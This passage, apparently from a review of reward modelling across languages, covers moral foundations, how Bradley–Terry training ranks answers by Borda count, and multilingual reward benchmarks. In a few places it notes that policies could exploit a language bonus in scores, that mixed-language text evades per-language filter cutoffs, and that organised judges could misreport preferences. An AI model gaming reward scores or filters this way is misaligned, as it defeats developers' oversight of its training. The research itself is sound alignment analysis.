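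If Wierzbicka is right, any moral concept can be explained, given enough sentences. Linguists disagree about whether every language has all these basic meanings. Thompson and colleagues say their results don't rule them out. Hsieh and Lian place their theory between Wierzbicka's position and the view that translation is indeterminate everywhere.

### Moral foundations as a test case

Researchers who compare values across countries need questions that mean the same thing in each. One well-known attempt to write them comes from moral foundations theory, which describes five types of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Christian and colleagues' word list takes its five moral types from this theory. Jonathan Haidt and the other psychologists who developed it think all humans are prepared to learn these concerns.

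Mohammad Atari and co-authors revised the theory's questionnaire in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023). "WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which describes most of the people psychologists study. The main change was to split fairness into equality, where everyone gets the same, and proportionality, where people get what they have earned. Many respondents care about one and not the other, so a single fairness score had hidden a disagreement. This fits Wierzbicka's suspicion of the word "fair", because the English word had seemed to name one basic human concern until better data showed that it covered two.

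The new questionnaire has 36 statements, six for each foundation, and respondents rate how well each one describes them. The researchers wrote it in English and used translations in non-English-speaking countries. To check such translations, researchers usually have a second translator put them back into English without seeing the original. This catches mistakes in the wording, but it can't reveal a local concern missing from the English version, because a perfect translation would leave it out as well.

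Even a good translation may not give comparable scores. Psychologists model a person's rating of a statement as

x = τ + λη + ε

where η is how much the person cares about the foundation, λ is how strongly the statement reflects that concern, τ is the rating the statement would get when η is zero, and ε covers everything else. To compare the average scores of two populations, researchers need λ and τ to be about the same in both.

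One of the authority statements is about obedience to parents. Suppose people in some country value *xiào* highly but have no particular respect for bosses or officials. They will rate that statement higher than expected from their general attitude to authority, so τ is higher there. If τ is one point higher, the country's average authority score will be about 0.17 points too high, because the statement is one of six. Atari and co-authors tested for this kind of problem in 19 populations with a method that looks for large differences in λ and τ but tolerates small ones. They concluded that the questionnaire works well across cultures. They also found that the foundations relate to each other differently from place to place, so a concern that is central in one population may be marginal in another.

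The more serious complaint is about the categories themselves. *Beyond English*, a review of psychological text analysis, describes the risk that when a scheme from one culture is applied to another, some of its categories may not exist there or may work differently. This could happen with *xiào*. Looking after a sick parent would count as care, obeying a parent as authority, and standing by the family perhaps as loyalty. A person could score high on all three without having the concept, and six averages can't show whether these concerns belong together as one duty. It is also hard to say which foundation would cover the idea in *ubuntu* that people become fully human through others.

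Supporters of the theory can reply that they meant the foundations as starting points from which each culture builds its own virtues, not as a complete list of moral concepts. They have also been open to adding more foundations. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a developer who uses the six scores to check whether a reward model has kept *xiào*, since a model could match a population's averages and still never express the concept.

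### Explanations that a reward model can score

Unlike a questionnaire with fixed categories, a reward model scores a whole answer. It doesn't need an English word for *xiào* if the answer explains the idea and applies it to the user's situation. None of the evidence above shows that such explanations fail, so a missing word or phrase doesn't make the loss of the concept inevitable, but developers do have to make sure that someone writes the explanation.

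Bremerman, Joshi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about how people would judge it. In *Translating the Untranslatable*, they list 13 sources of difficulty, including puns, verb forms and customs, and six ways to compensate. A translator can:

- replace the expression with one that has a similar effect
- add an explanation
- keep the foreign word
- translate it literally
- offer several options
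- paraphrase it.

The researchers had GPT-4o write Spanish and Japanese sentences that pose these difficulties and translate each into English seven times, once with each method and once with no special instruction. Bilingual speakers then ranked the seven versions.

On average, participants ranked the version with an added explanation highest and the one with an unexplained foreign word lowest. Several said that translations containing foreign words felt incomplete or wrong. The order depended on the translation problem, and foreign words did better when the sentence was about a local custom. Explanations were even more popular when participants imagined the translation was for a textbook, and less popular when they imagined it was for a film.

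Reward models are trained on rankings like these. The rankings suggest that English-speaking judges would give a low score to an answer that uses the word *xiào* without explaining it, and might give a high score to one that adds a sentence or two of explanation. This is only a guess, because Bremerman and colleagues asked about translations of single sentences, not about moral advice. Judges who want brief advice might react more like the people who imagined a film.

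Often it is the judge who needs the explanation, not the user. A Mandarin speaker who asks in Mandarin about an ailing parent doesn't need a definition of *xiào*, and might find one patronising. But if a developer translates the answer into English for people to rank, those people need the definition. The developer could ask the translator to add notes for the judges without changing the answer. Ordinary machine translation rarely adds such notes, so judges would normally rank an answer that just says "filial duty".

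Notes have a limit, however. Suppose one answer presents *xiào* as obedience and another allows for gentle objection. An English-speaking judge can easily understand both, but cannot tell that the first gets the concept wrong, and may well prefer it because it is shorter. To rank the answers correctly, the developer needs a judge who already knows what *xiào* means.

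## What one score does with moral disagreement

Judges who know exactly what *xiào* means can still disagree about how much it should count. Some will rank the answer based on duty first, others will rank it last, and a reward model has to combine these rankings into one score. Voting rules also combine conflicting rankings, and under ideal conditions the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does.

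### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's verdict but isn't an input to the reward model. The judge's identity is usually hidden because developers pool everyone's comparisons anonymously. The standard a judge applies is usually hidden too. In the HH-RLHF preference dataset, some comparisons record which answer is more helpful and others record which is less harmful, but a reward model trained on the mixture receives no input indicating which standard was used.

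They show that Bradley–Terry training then ranks answers by their Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. If a prompt has n candidate answers, the Borda count of answer y is

B(y) = Σ P(y ≻ y′) / (n − 1)

where P(y ≻ y′) is the share of judges who prefer y to y′, and the sum runs over the other n − 1 answers. It is the average chance that y beats one of its rivals.

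The proof is short. At the best-fitting scores, a tiny change to any one score doesn't change the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) is zero. Working this out gives

Σ σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Σ P(y ≻ y′)

with both sums over the rivals of y. The left side is the number of rivals the reward model expects y to beat, and the right side is the number it beats on average in the data, which is (n − 1) · B(y). Now add ½ to both sides, as if y had also tied with itself. The left side becomes F(r(y)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all n answers z. F is the same function for every answer, and it increases with t. So one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

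*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation in this proof to Ernst Zermelo's work on ranking tournament players. (Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences.) The paper also states the ideal conditions for the theorem, which concerns the candidate answers to a single prompt. The theorem assumes that developers know the true share of judges on each side of every comparison, which would take unlimited data, and that they draw both answers in a comparison independently from the same pool. The reward model must be free to give each answer any score. A best fit must also exist. It may not if some answer wins every comparison, because that answer's score would grow without limit, but a small penalty on large scores prevents this.

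DPO also has no theory of whose preferences count, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out.

### The ailing parent, with numbers

Suppose the judges of the three answers about the ailing parent rank them like this:

| Share of judges | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | Duty | Counsellor | Autonomy |
| 40% | Autonomy | Counsellor | Duty |
| 10% | Counsellor | Duty | Autonomy |
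| 10% | Counsellor | Autonomy | Duty |

The counsellor answer beats the duty answer 60–40, because only the first group prefers the duty answer. It also beats the autonomy answer 60–40, and the judges split evenly between duty and autonomy. The Borda counts are therefore 0.60 for the counsellor answer and (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45 for each of the others.

To find the scores, set duty and autonomy to zero. The counsellor answer must then score ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, because σ(0.405) = 0.6. If the policy was equally likely to write each answer before training, ideal training has this effect:

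| | Duty | Counsellor | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges who ranked it first | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Policy after training, β = 1 | 29% | 43% | 29% |
| Policy after training, β = 0.1 | 1.7% | 97% | 1.7% |

With a weak drift penalty, the policy almost always gives the answer that only a fifth of the judges ranked first. The duty answer falls from one reply in three to one in sixty. The model may still be able to write it on request, so this is disuse rather than forgetting. The judges who hold *xiào* could also call the change misranking, because they put the duty answer first and its score ties for last.

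The Bradley–Terry model fits these judges perfectly, predicting the 60–40, 60–40 and 50–50 splits in the data. A population in which everyone has the same opinion, mildly prefers the counsellor answer and chooses a little inconsistently would produce the same splits. So a developer who checks how well the reward model predicts the comparisons would find no error and no sign that 80% of the judges belong to two opposed camps.

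A contractor who ranks all three answers reveals which camp they belong to, but developers usually split the ranking into pairs before fitting the score, and the pairs don't show it. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to work out what types of judge a population contains and in what proportions, while one comparison from each is not enough.

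### Is the counsellor answer a fair compromise?

If the chatbot can give only one reply, the counsellor answer is easy to defend. It beats each rival 60–40, so a majority vote on each pair would also choose it, and nobody ranks it last. Always giving the duty answer would displease the 60% of judges who prefer the counsellor answer.

Halpern and colleagues describe this as typical of the Borda rule, which favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers with intense but narrower support. They also mention the classic criticism that the rule gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones. Advice to see a counsellor is a fairly bland reply to a question about what one owes a parent. An answer that gives real weight to a thick moral concept tends to attract both strong support and strong opposition, so a rule that penalises polarising answers could work against such concepts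 across many prompts. In this example, however, it penalises autonomy and duty equally.

The 97% is harder to defend. A developer could raise β to keep more variety, but the same β usually applies to every prompt, so the policy would also learn less from judgements about accuracy or clarity, where nearly everyone agrees. Getting rid of the score wouldn't necessarily help either. Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues review, uses the pairwise preferences directly to find a policy that no other policy can beat by majority. The counsellor answer beats both rivals, so without a drift penalty this method would give it 100% of the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) makes the related point that RLHF without the penalty cannot reflect a lack of consensus, because the policy always picks the Borda winner. The loss of variety in this example comes from looking for one best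 answer, which a developer can do with or without a scalar score.

The compromise also depends on who is in the pool. Suppose a developer hires mostly people who put autonomy first, so 60% favour autonomy, 20% favour duty and, as before, 20% favour the counsellor answer. The Borda counts are now 0.25 for duty, 0.60 for the counsellor answer and 0.65 for autonomy. With β at 0.1, the trained policy gives the autonomy answer about 81% of the time, the counsellor answer 19%, and the duty answer about once in 150,000 replies. Duty now loses far more than autonomy, only because fewer of its supporters were among the judges. If English-speaking annotators are less likely to put *xiào* first, a mostly English-speaking pool would produce this kind of loss repeatedly. A different pool would prevent it without changing the form of the score.

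### When the majority's favourite loses

Borda and majority voting can produce different winners. Suppose 55% of judges rank the answers duty, counsellor, autonomy, and 45% rank them counsellor, autonomy, duty. Duty beats each rival 55–45, but its Borda count is 0.55. The counsellor answer gets (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.725, since 45% prefer it to duty and everyone prefers it to the autonomy answer. The best-fitting scores put the counsellor answer about 0.53 ahead of duty, and with β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the counsellor answer over duty by about 200.

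Social choice theorists call an option that beats every rival in a head-to-head majority vote a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose such an option as a known fault that reward learning inherits from the Borda count. In this population, a majority would no longer choose the compromise in a direct vote, so the defence of the counsellor answer is weaker.

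The autonomy answer decides the result even though nobody ranks it first. Without it, duty would beat the counsellor answer 55–45. With it, the counsellor answer wins because it easily beats the autonomy answer. If the base model writes three paraphrases of the autonomy answer instead of one, the counsellor answer's Borda count rises further, to 0.86, while duty's stays at 0.55, even though nobody's preferences have changed. This matters because language models tend to repeat themselves, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues found in their five-country survey that the default answers mostly leaned towards values such as autonomy.

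Some ways to repair this keep the single score. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, although someone must first decide when two answers count as close. That may be difficult for moral concepts, because a network trained mostly on English could treat an answer that presents *xiào* as obedience and one that allows for gentle objection as paraphrases. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that another reweighting makes the score agree with unanimous verdicts and with the majority's ranking when there is one. In the 55–45 population, such a score would rank duty first.

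Many developers already use a cruder method, collecting several verdicts on each pair and keeping only the majority's choice. As Halpern and colleagues explain, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. The change would keep duty from losing in the 55–45 population. But with the original three camps, it would record a 60–40 split as if everyone had agreed, so the reward model would learn an even larger gap in favour of the counsellor answer.

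### Tactical judges and strong feelings

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that people can sometimes gain under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. In the 55–45 population, the majority could pretend to rank the counsellor answer last. Its Borda count would fall to 0.45, autonomy would rise to 0.50, and duty would win with 0.55. Paid contractors who judge unrelated prompts have little reason to try this, and most wouldn't know how, but an organised group that wanted a chatbot to express its values might try it.

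The Borda count also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This helps the majority slightly but does much greater harm to the students who need a grant to afford college. Similarly, a judge who would consider it a disgrace to abandon a parent has the same influence on a comparison as one who finds the duty answer slightly too long.

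Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the comparison data don't show how strongly judges feel. Even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always identify the answer with the highest average value to the judges, because populations with different strengths of feeling can make identical choices. Whether that is bad depends on the case. They point out that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A developer who wanted to protect *xiào* because its holders care deeply about it would have to do the same for any other view that people hold as intensely.

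### How real reward models treat disagreement

Real reward models can't give each answer whatever score fits best, because the same network has to score all of them. Halpern and colleagues prove that when a reward model takes a weighted sum of fixed features, there are populations in which every judge prefers one answer to another and the fitted score still ranks them the wrong way round. The Borda count never does this. The weights have to suit all the comparisons at once, so the fit may get a unanimous preference wrong to gain accuracy elsewhere. Comparisons that depend on a rare moral concept seem especially exposed to this, since they would be a handful among thousands about tone or length. The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

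The evidence about ordinary disagreement is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. After setting aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, it found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other.

Most of these disagreements weren't moral. The researchers examined samples by hand and found that the most common cause was length, which played a part in 38% of cases in one dataset and 44% in the other. Format, level of difficulty and ambiguous prompts were also common causes. Some disagreements did involve values. One user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and annotators disagreed over whether the chatbot should reject the idea or list methods. Disagreements over safety refusals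 like this one made up 16% of the sample from one dataset and none of the sample from the other.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained Bradley–Terry reward models and measured how strongly they favoured the answer they scored higher. In the dataset with more disagreement, a reward model trained on majority labels gave that answer a 79% chance of winning on average when the annotators agreed, and a 66% chance even when most annotators had called the pair a tie. Score gaps were about as large when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's verdict.

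The Borda theorem implies a milder result, because a nearly even split should produce a small gap. The difference probably arises because a reward model is seldom trained on enough verdicts about one pair to reflect that people are divided, so its scores depend on how similar answers fared. If so, the gap of 0.405 in the running example is too small, and a real reward model might well score the counsellor answer as if nearly everyone preferred it.

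### When the prompt identifies the group

All of this concerns disagreement that nothing in the reward model's input explains. But the score r(x, y) depends on the prompt x as well as the answer y, so a fact about the judges is hidden only if the prompt doesn't reveal it.

In the original population, 40% put duty first, 40% put autonomy first and 20% prefer the counsellor answer. If the first camp judges only Mandarin prompts, the second judges only English ones, and the remaining judges are divided equally between the two, then 80% of the judges of Mandarin prompts rank the answers duty, counsellor, autonomy. The Borda counts for a Mandarin prompt are 0.85 for duty, 0.60 for the counsellor answer and 0.05 for autonomy. Ideal training with β at 1 makes the policy write the duty answer 71% of the time in Mandarin, and with β at 0.1 it writes hardly anything else. The policy writes the autonomy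 answer equally often in English. The judges, their opinions and the number of scores per answer are the same as before, but training no longer erases *xiào*.

So the theorem shows what happens when a score has to be the same for people who disagree, not that a single score must erase a concept. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) draws a similar lesson for judgements about humanitarian aid, and makes the participant's context an input to the model.

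Developers can benefit from this only if the language of a prompt provides information about the judge. If they translate English comparisons into Mandarin and keep the original labels, as Lee and colleagues did, it provides none, and the reward model learns to apply English speakers' verdicts to Mandarin prompts. Transfer between languages may also make it harder for one score to serve many languages. The more fully a reward model applies what it learned from English to Mandarin, the more difficult it may be for it to learn from a few thousand Mandarin judgements that the right ranking depends on the language.

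Language is a rough guide to values. Plenty of Mandarin speakers would put autonomy first, and with β at 0.1 they would almost never see the autonomy answer. Someone who grew up with *xiào* may ask for advice in English. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that people mostly disagreed with others in their own country, which no language cue could resolve. The content of the prompt can be more informative. If a user writes "I know what my parents would expect of me, and I think they're right", a reward model could learn to favour the duty answer for that user in any language.

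### Evidence that the hidden fact can be moral

Judges might disagree mostly because of mood or attention, in which case their moral values would hardly matter. To find out, researchers need to know each judge's values, which preference datasets rarely record. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, collected this information for a related task, judging whether online comments are offensive. They recruited 4,309 annotators, balanced by age and gender, in 21 countries grouped into eight regions. The annotators rated 4,554 comments and completed the revised moral foundations questionnaire, which gave each person a score on six moral foundations.

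Davani and colleagues found that what people considered offensive differed substantially between regions, and their analysis indicates that individual moral values shape these differences. They also grouped the annotators into six clusters by moral profile, regardless of where they lived, and measured how much people agreed within each cluster and within each region. A companion study by the same team found that individual moral concerns, chiefly care and purity, vary across cultures and partly explain the regional differences. The team also found that popular models for detecting toxic language matched the judgements of annotators from some regions, and with some moral outlooks, better than others.

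A follow-up, *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026), suggests more caution. The researchers split the *D3CODE* annotators into two random halves with similar backgrounds and analysed each half separately. Their statistical model allowed for some comments being more offensive and some people being harsher judges. They had more than 139,000 ratings, with an average of about 32 annotators per comment, which let them check whether a pattern in one half also appeared in the other.

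Only about half of the patterns did. Care was the only annotator characteristic with a clear effect by itself in both halves, so the result for purity looks less secure. Other effects appeared only when characteristics were combined, such as living in China and valuing equality. Maurer and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from how particular people react to particular comments. Their method is designed to leave out small or uncertain effects, so the other moral foundations may still matter. But an annotator's region and six moral scores clearly leave a lot of disagreement unexplained, and it would stay hidden from a reward model that received them as input.

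Recording demographic details may reveal even less. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) had annotators judge material about "cancelling" public figures and found no statistically significant relationship between the annotators' moral profiles and their gender, age or type of stake in the issue. So a developer who balances a pool of judges by age and gender can't assume it is morally balanced.

*D3CODE* is limited in what it can show about translation because every comment was in English and every annotator had to be fluent in it. Annotators in Egypt and Mexico therefore read the same words, and the text contained no information about whose judgement a model was predicting. The Borda theorem applies most directly in this situation. If the annotators had judged comments in Arabic and Spanish, a single model might have used the language as a cue to learn some of the regional differences. Fluent English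 speakers may also be unusual in their own countries. They have probably had more contact with English moral vocabulary than their neighbours, so the real differences between regions could be larger than those *D3CODE* recorded.

Existing datasets tend to cover several languages or measure their annotators' moral values, but not both. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of datasets that preserve disagreement, lists annotators' country, language, age, gender and education for Community Alignment, the five-language preference dataset, but no measure of their moral values. MFRC, a collection of texts labelled for moral sentiment, includes its annotators' answers to a moral foundations questionnaire, but it is entirely in English.

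## Do reward models judge the same content alike in every language?

A single score can serve groups that disagree if the language of the prompt indicates whose judgement the reward model should predict. But scores may also vary with language for worse reasons, for instance because the model handles Hindi less well than English. Researchers have tested for this in three main ways: translating pairs of answers to see whether the better one still scores higher, comparing the scores themselves across languages, and asking questions about particular cultures, where the right answer varies from place to place. These tests partly conflict because they are based on different assumptions about what a good reward model should do.

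### Does the better answer still win?

Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024), in *M-RewardBench*, took an English benchmark that pairs each prompt with a preferred answer and a rejected one. They translated about 2,870 of these items into 23 languages with Google Translate, had people check the translations, and tested 25 reward models.

All the reward models did worse in other languages than in English. Accuracy fell by an average of 3 points for generative judges, and by more than 8 points both for scalar reward models and for models trained with DPO, whose score is implicit. Some models varied little across languages, such as GPT-4 Turbo, which scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language when used as a judge. At the other extreme, a scalar model from the Tülu family picked the right answer 75.2% of the time in Portuguese and 56.3% in Hindi, when guessing would give 50%. Among the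 ten best reward models, the average drop was about 6 points for chat and for safety, but only 2 points for reasoning.

The drop in accuracy understates how often verdicts change, since a reversal from wrong to right offsets one from right to wrong. Gureja and colleagues therefore also compared each reward model's verdicts with its own verdicts in English, using Cohen's κ:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

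Here p_o is the share of items with the same verdict in both languages, and p_e is the share that would match by chance. No reward model reached 1, which would be perfect agreement, and most of the reversals were in ordinary chat. κ isn't a count of reversals, but the accuracy figures put a floor under that count. If accuracy falls by 20 points, at least 20% of the verdicts must have changed. Two of the ten best reward models lost slightly more than 20 points on chat, averaged across languages, so they must have reversed about a fifth of their chat verdicts or more. (The floor is approximate, because the translated benchmark leaves out some of the English items.)

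Some of the gap with English is due to the translation. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with NLLB, a weaker open translation system, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. They didn't try human translations, which might have narrowed the gap further.

The benchmark is a reasonable check on whether a reward model can read Hindi, but because its labels are English, it can't show whether Hindi speakers would agree with the verdict. The researchers removed items that depend on English and translate badly, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". That was sensible for their purpose, but it left mostly items that translate well.

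Gureja and colleagues asked native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish to judge a sample of their benchmark. The speakers agreed with the English labels 80–87% of the time before the researchers revised the items, and 94–98% afterwards. Most of the disagreements arose when a speaker preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers attributed these to annotation error and settled them in discussion with the annotators. A real difference in values would have looked the same, though the researchers may well be right. In one of their Indonesian examples, someone wants to treat anxiety with valerian root or kava. One answer refuses to explain how to prepare them and the other offers general guidance, and it isn't obvious that people everywhere would want the refusal. The researchers say that the benchmark doesn't test cultural preferences.

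### Does the same answer get the same score?

Accuracy only shows which of two answers scored higher. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) examined the scores themselves. They scored items from M-RewardBench and the English originals, 23 languages in all, with four scalar reward models and four language-model judges that rate answers from 1 to 5.

Answers scored higher in languages that a model knows less well. For the scalar reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, was −0.81. Greek, Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi had the highest averages and English had the lowest. The language-model judges gave the same content an average of 3.71 in Hindi and 3.20 in Italian.

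Chinese scored nearly as low as English, so an answer based on *xiào* would not score higher for being in Mandarin. The reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen gave Chinese its lowest average in three of the benchmark's four categories. This fits Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that reward models score answers more strictly in languages they handle well.

Language explained only 1% to 17% of the variation in scores, depending on the reward model and the category. But even a modest shift matters if a developer uses a cut-off, for example to filter out harmful answers or weak training examples. For each reward model and category, Zhou and colleagues applied the same cut-off to every language, set at the median score, and compared how many answers passed. On the harder chat questions, the gap in pass rates between the most and least favoured languages was 43 percentage points. The four reward models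 averaged 83–91% accuracy on chat and safety, but accuracy was a poor guide to these gaps, which could reach 34 points even where accuracy was above 95%.

The clearest example is a reward model called Skywork-LLaMA. On safety items, it picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but 23% of the English answers passed the same cut-off as 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One prompt asks why free speech leads to hate speech. The preferred answer challenges the premise, while the rejected answer accepts it. Skywork-LLaMA ranked the two correctly in both languages, but it scored the rejected answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. A filter with a single cut-off between those scores would block only the English version.

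### When a shift matters

Suppose the score of an answer y in language ℓ is

s(y, ℓ) = f(y) + b(ℓ)

where f(y) depends on the content and b(ℓ) is a constant bonus for the language. As in *CroCo*, the bonus cancels when both answers are in the same language, so it changes neither their ranking nor the effect of training on them.

A filter judges each answer on its own. It keeps an answer if the content score plus the language bonus exceeds a threshold, f(y) + b(ℓ) > T, so the content score only has to exceed T − b(ℓ). If the bonus is 8 points larger in Ukrainian than in English, a Ukrainian answer can pass with a content score 8 points lower than an English answer would need.

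A policy that can choose its language is the other exception. If a reward model adds even one point to any answer in a particular language, training with a weak drift penalty could make the policy answer in that language almost every time. Zhou and colleagues warn that policies could learn to exploit this. Their experiment translated the prompt along with the answer, so it doesn't show that policies would. A policy can't choose the language of the user's question, and a bonus for the question's language cancels like any other constant.

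A constant bonus for a language also doesn't fit the erasure view, because it favours many languages with less text online and doesn't change how answers rank within any of them. A filter with one cut-off for all languages would let through more answers in Hindi than in English, including some that use Hindi moral concepts and some that are bad.

The shifts aren't entirely constant, though. Zhou and colleagues subtracted each language's average from its scores, which is equivalent to giving every language its own cut-off, and the gap in pass rates fell from 33.4 points to 11.6 on average. About a third of the gap remained, partly because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others, and partly because particular items score unusually high or low in particular languages. These item-specific differences made up 18.8% of the variation left after the subtraction, and no correction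 for a whole language can remove them. If a reward model underrated answers based on *xiào*, the error would be in that 18.8%, mixed up with translation errors, noise and real differences in meaning.

Separate cut-offs for each language also create a loophole, because a program has to identify the language first. Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English sentences, and a standard tool labelled 44% of these mixed prompts as English. When they applied the English cut-off to the mislabelled prompts, the pass rate rose from 50% to 75%.

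### Generosity or poor eyesight?

Zhou and colleagues suspected that reward models give higher scores when they are uncertain. They tested this by measuring surprise, or how improbable each answer was according to the underlying language model. Languages with more surprising text did get higher scores, with a rank correlation of +0.81. But the pattern didn't hold consistently within a language. On ordinary chat, more surprising answers tended to score lower in three of the four reward models. Even after accounting for surprise, knowing an answer's language usually improved predictions of its score, so uncertainty is at best part of the explanation.

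Their data can't exclude another explanation. They scored only the rejected answer from each pair. If a reward model is worse at detecting what is wrong with an answer in Hindi, it will score that answer closer to the average, which for a bad answer means higher. Good answers would then score lower in Hindi than in English. Two other results fit this explanation. Scores were most spread out in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, and accuracy is generally lower outside English.

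The difference matters because a weaker ability to tell good answers from bad doesn't cancel out when answers in the same language are compared. If the gap between the scores of good and bad answers is smaller in Hindi, training on those scores will improve a Hindi-speaking policy less, even if the reward model ranks the answers correctly. Scoring the preferred answers as well would be an easy way to check whether the gap is smaller.

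Translation may also have raised some scores legitimately, by softening a harmful answer. Zhou and colleagues say professionals did the translations, but Gureja and colleagues had used Google Translate and human checks. It is unclear how far the results apply to the strongest current models, because the most recent ones in the study, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, date from 2025. Those two showed the same pattern as judges, with pass-rate gaps of 14 to 33 points.

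### Questions with local answers

Both of these tests count the same verdict as right in every language. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a benchmark, CARB, in which the right verdict can differ between languages. It has 8,576 prompts in ten languages, which they treat as ten cultures, and covers everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and idioms. A reward model has to pick the best of four answers, so random guessing would score 25%. The researchers produced the right answers by giving strong language models reference material about the culture in question, and generally produced the wrong ones by giving models material about a different culture, such as American sources for a question about China.

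Qwen3-235B, a generative judge, scored highest overall with 76.5%. The best scalar model reached 73.0%, and seven of the top ten models were generative. In English, however, a scalar model led with 77.5%, and no generative judge in the top ten scored above 71.5%. Reward models did consistently well on safety, at around 80%. Values were the hardest domain, and results there also varied a lot between cultures.

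Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's CARB score predicts how well a policy trained with it performs. They trained copies of the same 8-billion-parameter policy, each with one of 17 reward models, on prompts in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, and measured how well the policies did on tests of cultural knowledge and open-ended questions. In a linear fit, the reward models' CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation between policies (r² above 0.6), while their M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%.

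That contrast owes a lot to one reward model. Its M-RewardBench accuracy was 31%, far worse than guessing between two answers, yet the policy trained on it did better than average. Such a low figure suggests that something went wrong in the test. The published scores cover two of the tasks for every policy, and refitting the lines without that reward model gives these values of r²:

| Task | CARB | M-RewardBench |
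| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEnD (everyday life in different cultures) | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| OMGEval (open-ended questions) | 0.65 | 0.23 |

CARB is still clearly the better predictor, but the translated benchmark is much more useful than the original comparison implies. CARB may also have had a small advantage, because some of the training prompts and some of its questions came from the same collection of cultural facts. The tasks mostly test knowledge of a culture, so a policy could do well on them and still give moral advice that people in that culture would reject.

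### Whose values are in the values domain?

CARB's questions about values come from the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o translate them from English, although the benchmark was designed to go beyond translation and values are its hardest part. The questions are mostly the same across cultures, even though the answers differ. Like the moral foundations questionnaire, the survey can't cover a concept that is missing from its English original.

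CARB's right answers are meant to fit public opinion in each culture. This improves on English labels, but it treats a culture as if it had one opinion. The five-country survey behind the Community Alignment dataset found that most disagreement was between people in the same country, and CARB would mark a reward model wrong for scoring a local minority's view highest.

It also isn't clear that people from these cultures checked the answers. The annotators were students. The researchers told them to acquire local knowledge from the source material, and they could read the text in back-translation. Their agreement on whether the supposedly right answers were appropriate was 72%. When GPT-4 checked the entire benchmark, the corresponding figure was 65%. Because the answer key is this uncertain, a reward model that scores in the seventies may be closer to the highest achievable score than it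 appears.

### Content, labels and wording

The part of the study closest to the problem of *xiào* is an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues altered answers and watched how the scores moved. One of the answers says that Chinese people value harmony within the group, and that respect and support between generations are a foundation of society. The researchers made four kinds of change:

- They replaced the central idea, so that the answer now said Chinese people value independence, and distance between generations.
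- They removed labels such as "Chinese".
- They translated the answer into another language.
- They reworded it without changing the meaning.

If a reward model has learned the subject, its score should change a lot when the content changes and only slightly when surface features change. This was true of only one of the five scalar reward models, the one with the highest CARB score, and of the top two of the five generative judges. In the other seven, surface changes affected the score more than the change of content did.

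If this carries over to advice, it is a plausible way for misranking to happen. A weak reward model might give almost the same score to an answer based on filial duty and one based on autonomy, provided both sound suitably Chinese. Training would then have little reason to prefer the answer that fits the user's values, and differences in style could decide the outcome. (Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, Think-as-Locals, which trains a generative judge to write cultural criteria before its verdict.)

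The experiment used 100 items each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, all about everyday knowledge rather than values. The altered answer about China is wrong as a generalisation about Chinese people but not necessarily bad advice for a particular Chinese person, and a reward model could pass the test by knowing the stereotype.

### Is an equal score a success?

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when only the answer changes language. They kept the original prompt, translated the answer into ten languages, and measured consistency as

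e^(−k·|Δ|)

where Δ is the difference between the score in the prompt's language and the score in another language, and k sets how quickly consistency falls as the difference grows. This is closer to the situation of a policy that can switch languages. Consistency varied considerably. One scalar reward model was fairly steady when the prompt was in Chinese, and two others had a bias towards English. That doesn't sit easily with the finding that English gets the lowest scores, so which language a reward model favours may depend on whether the prompt is translated too.

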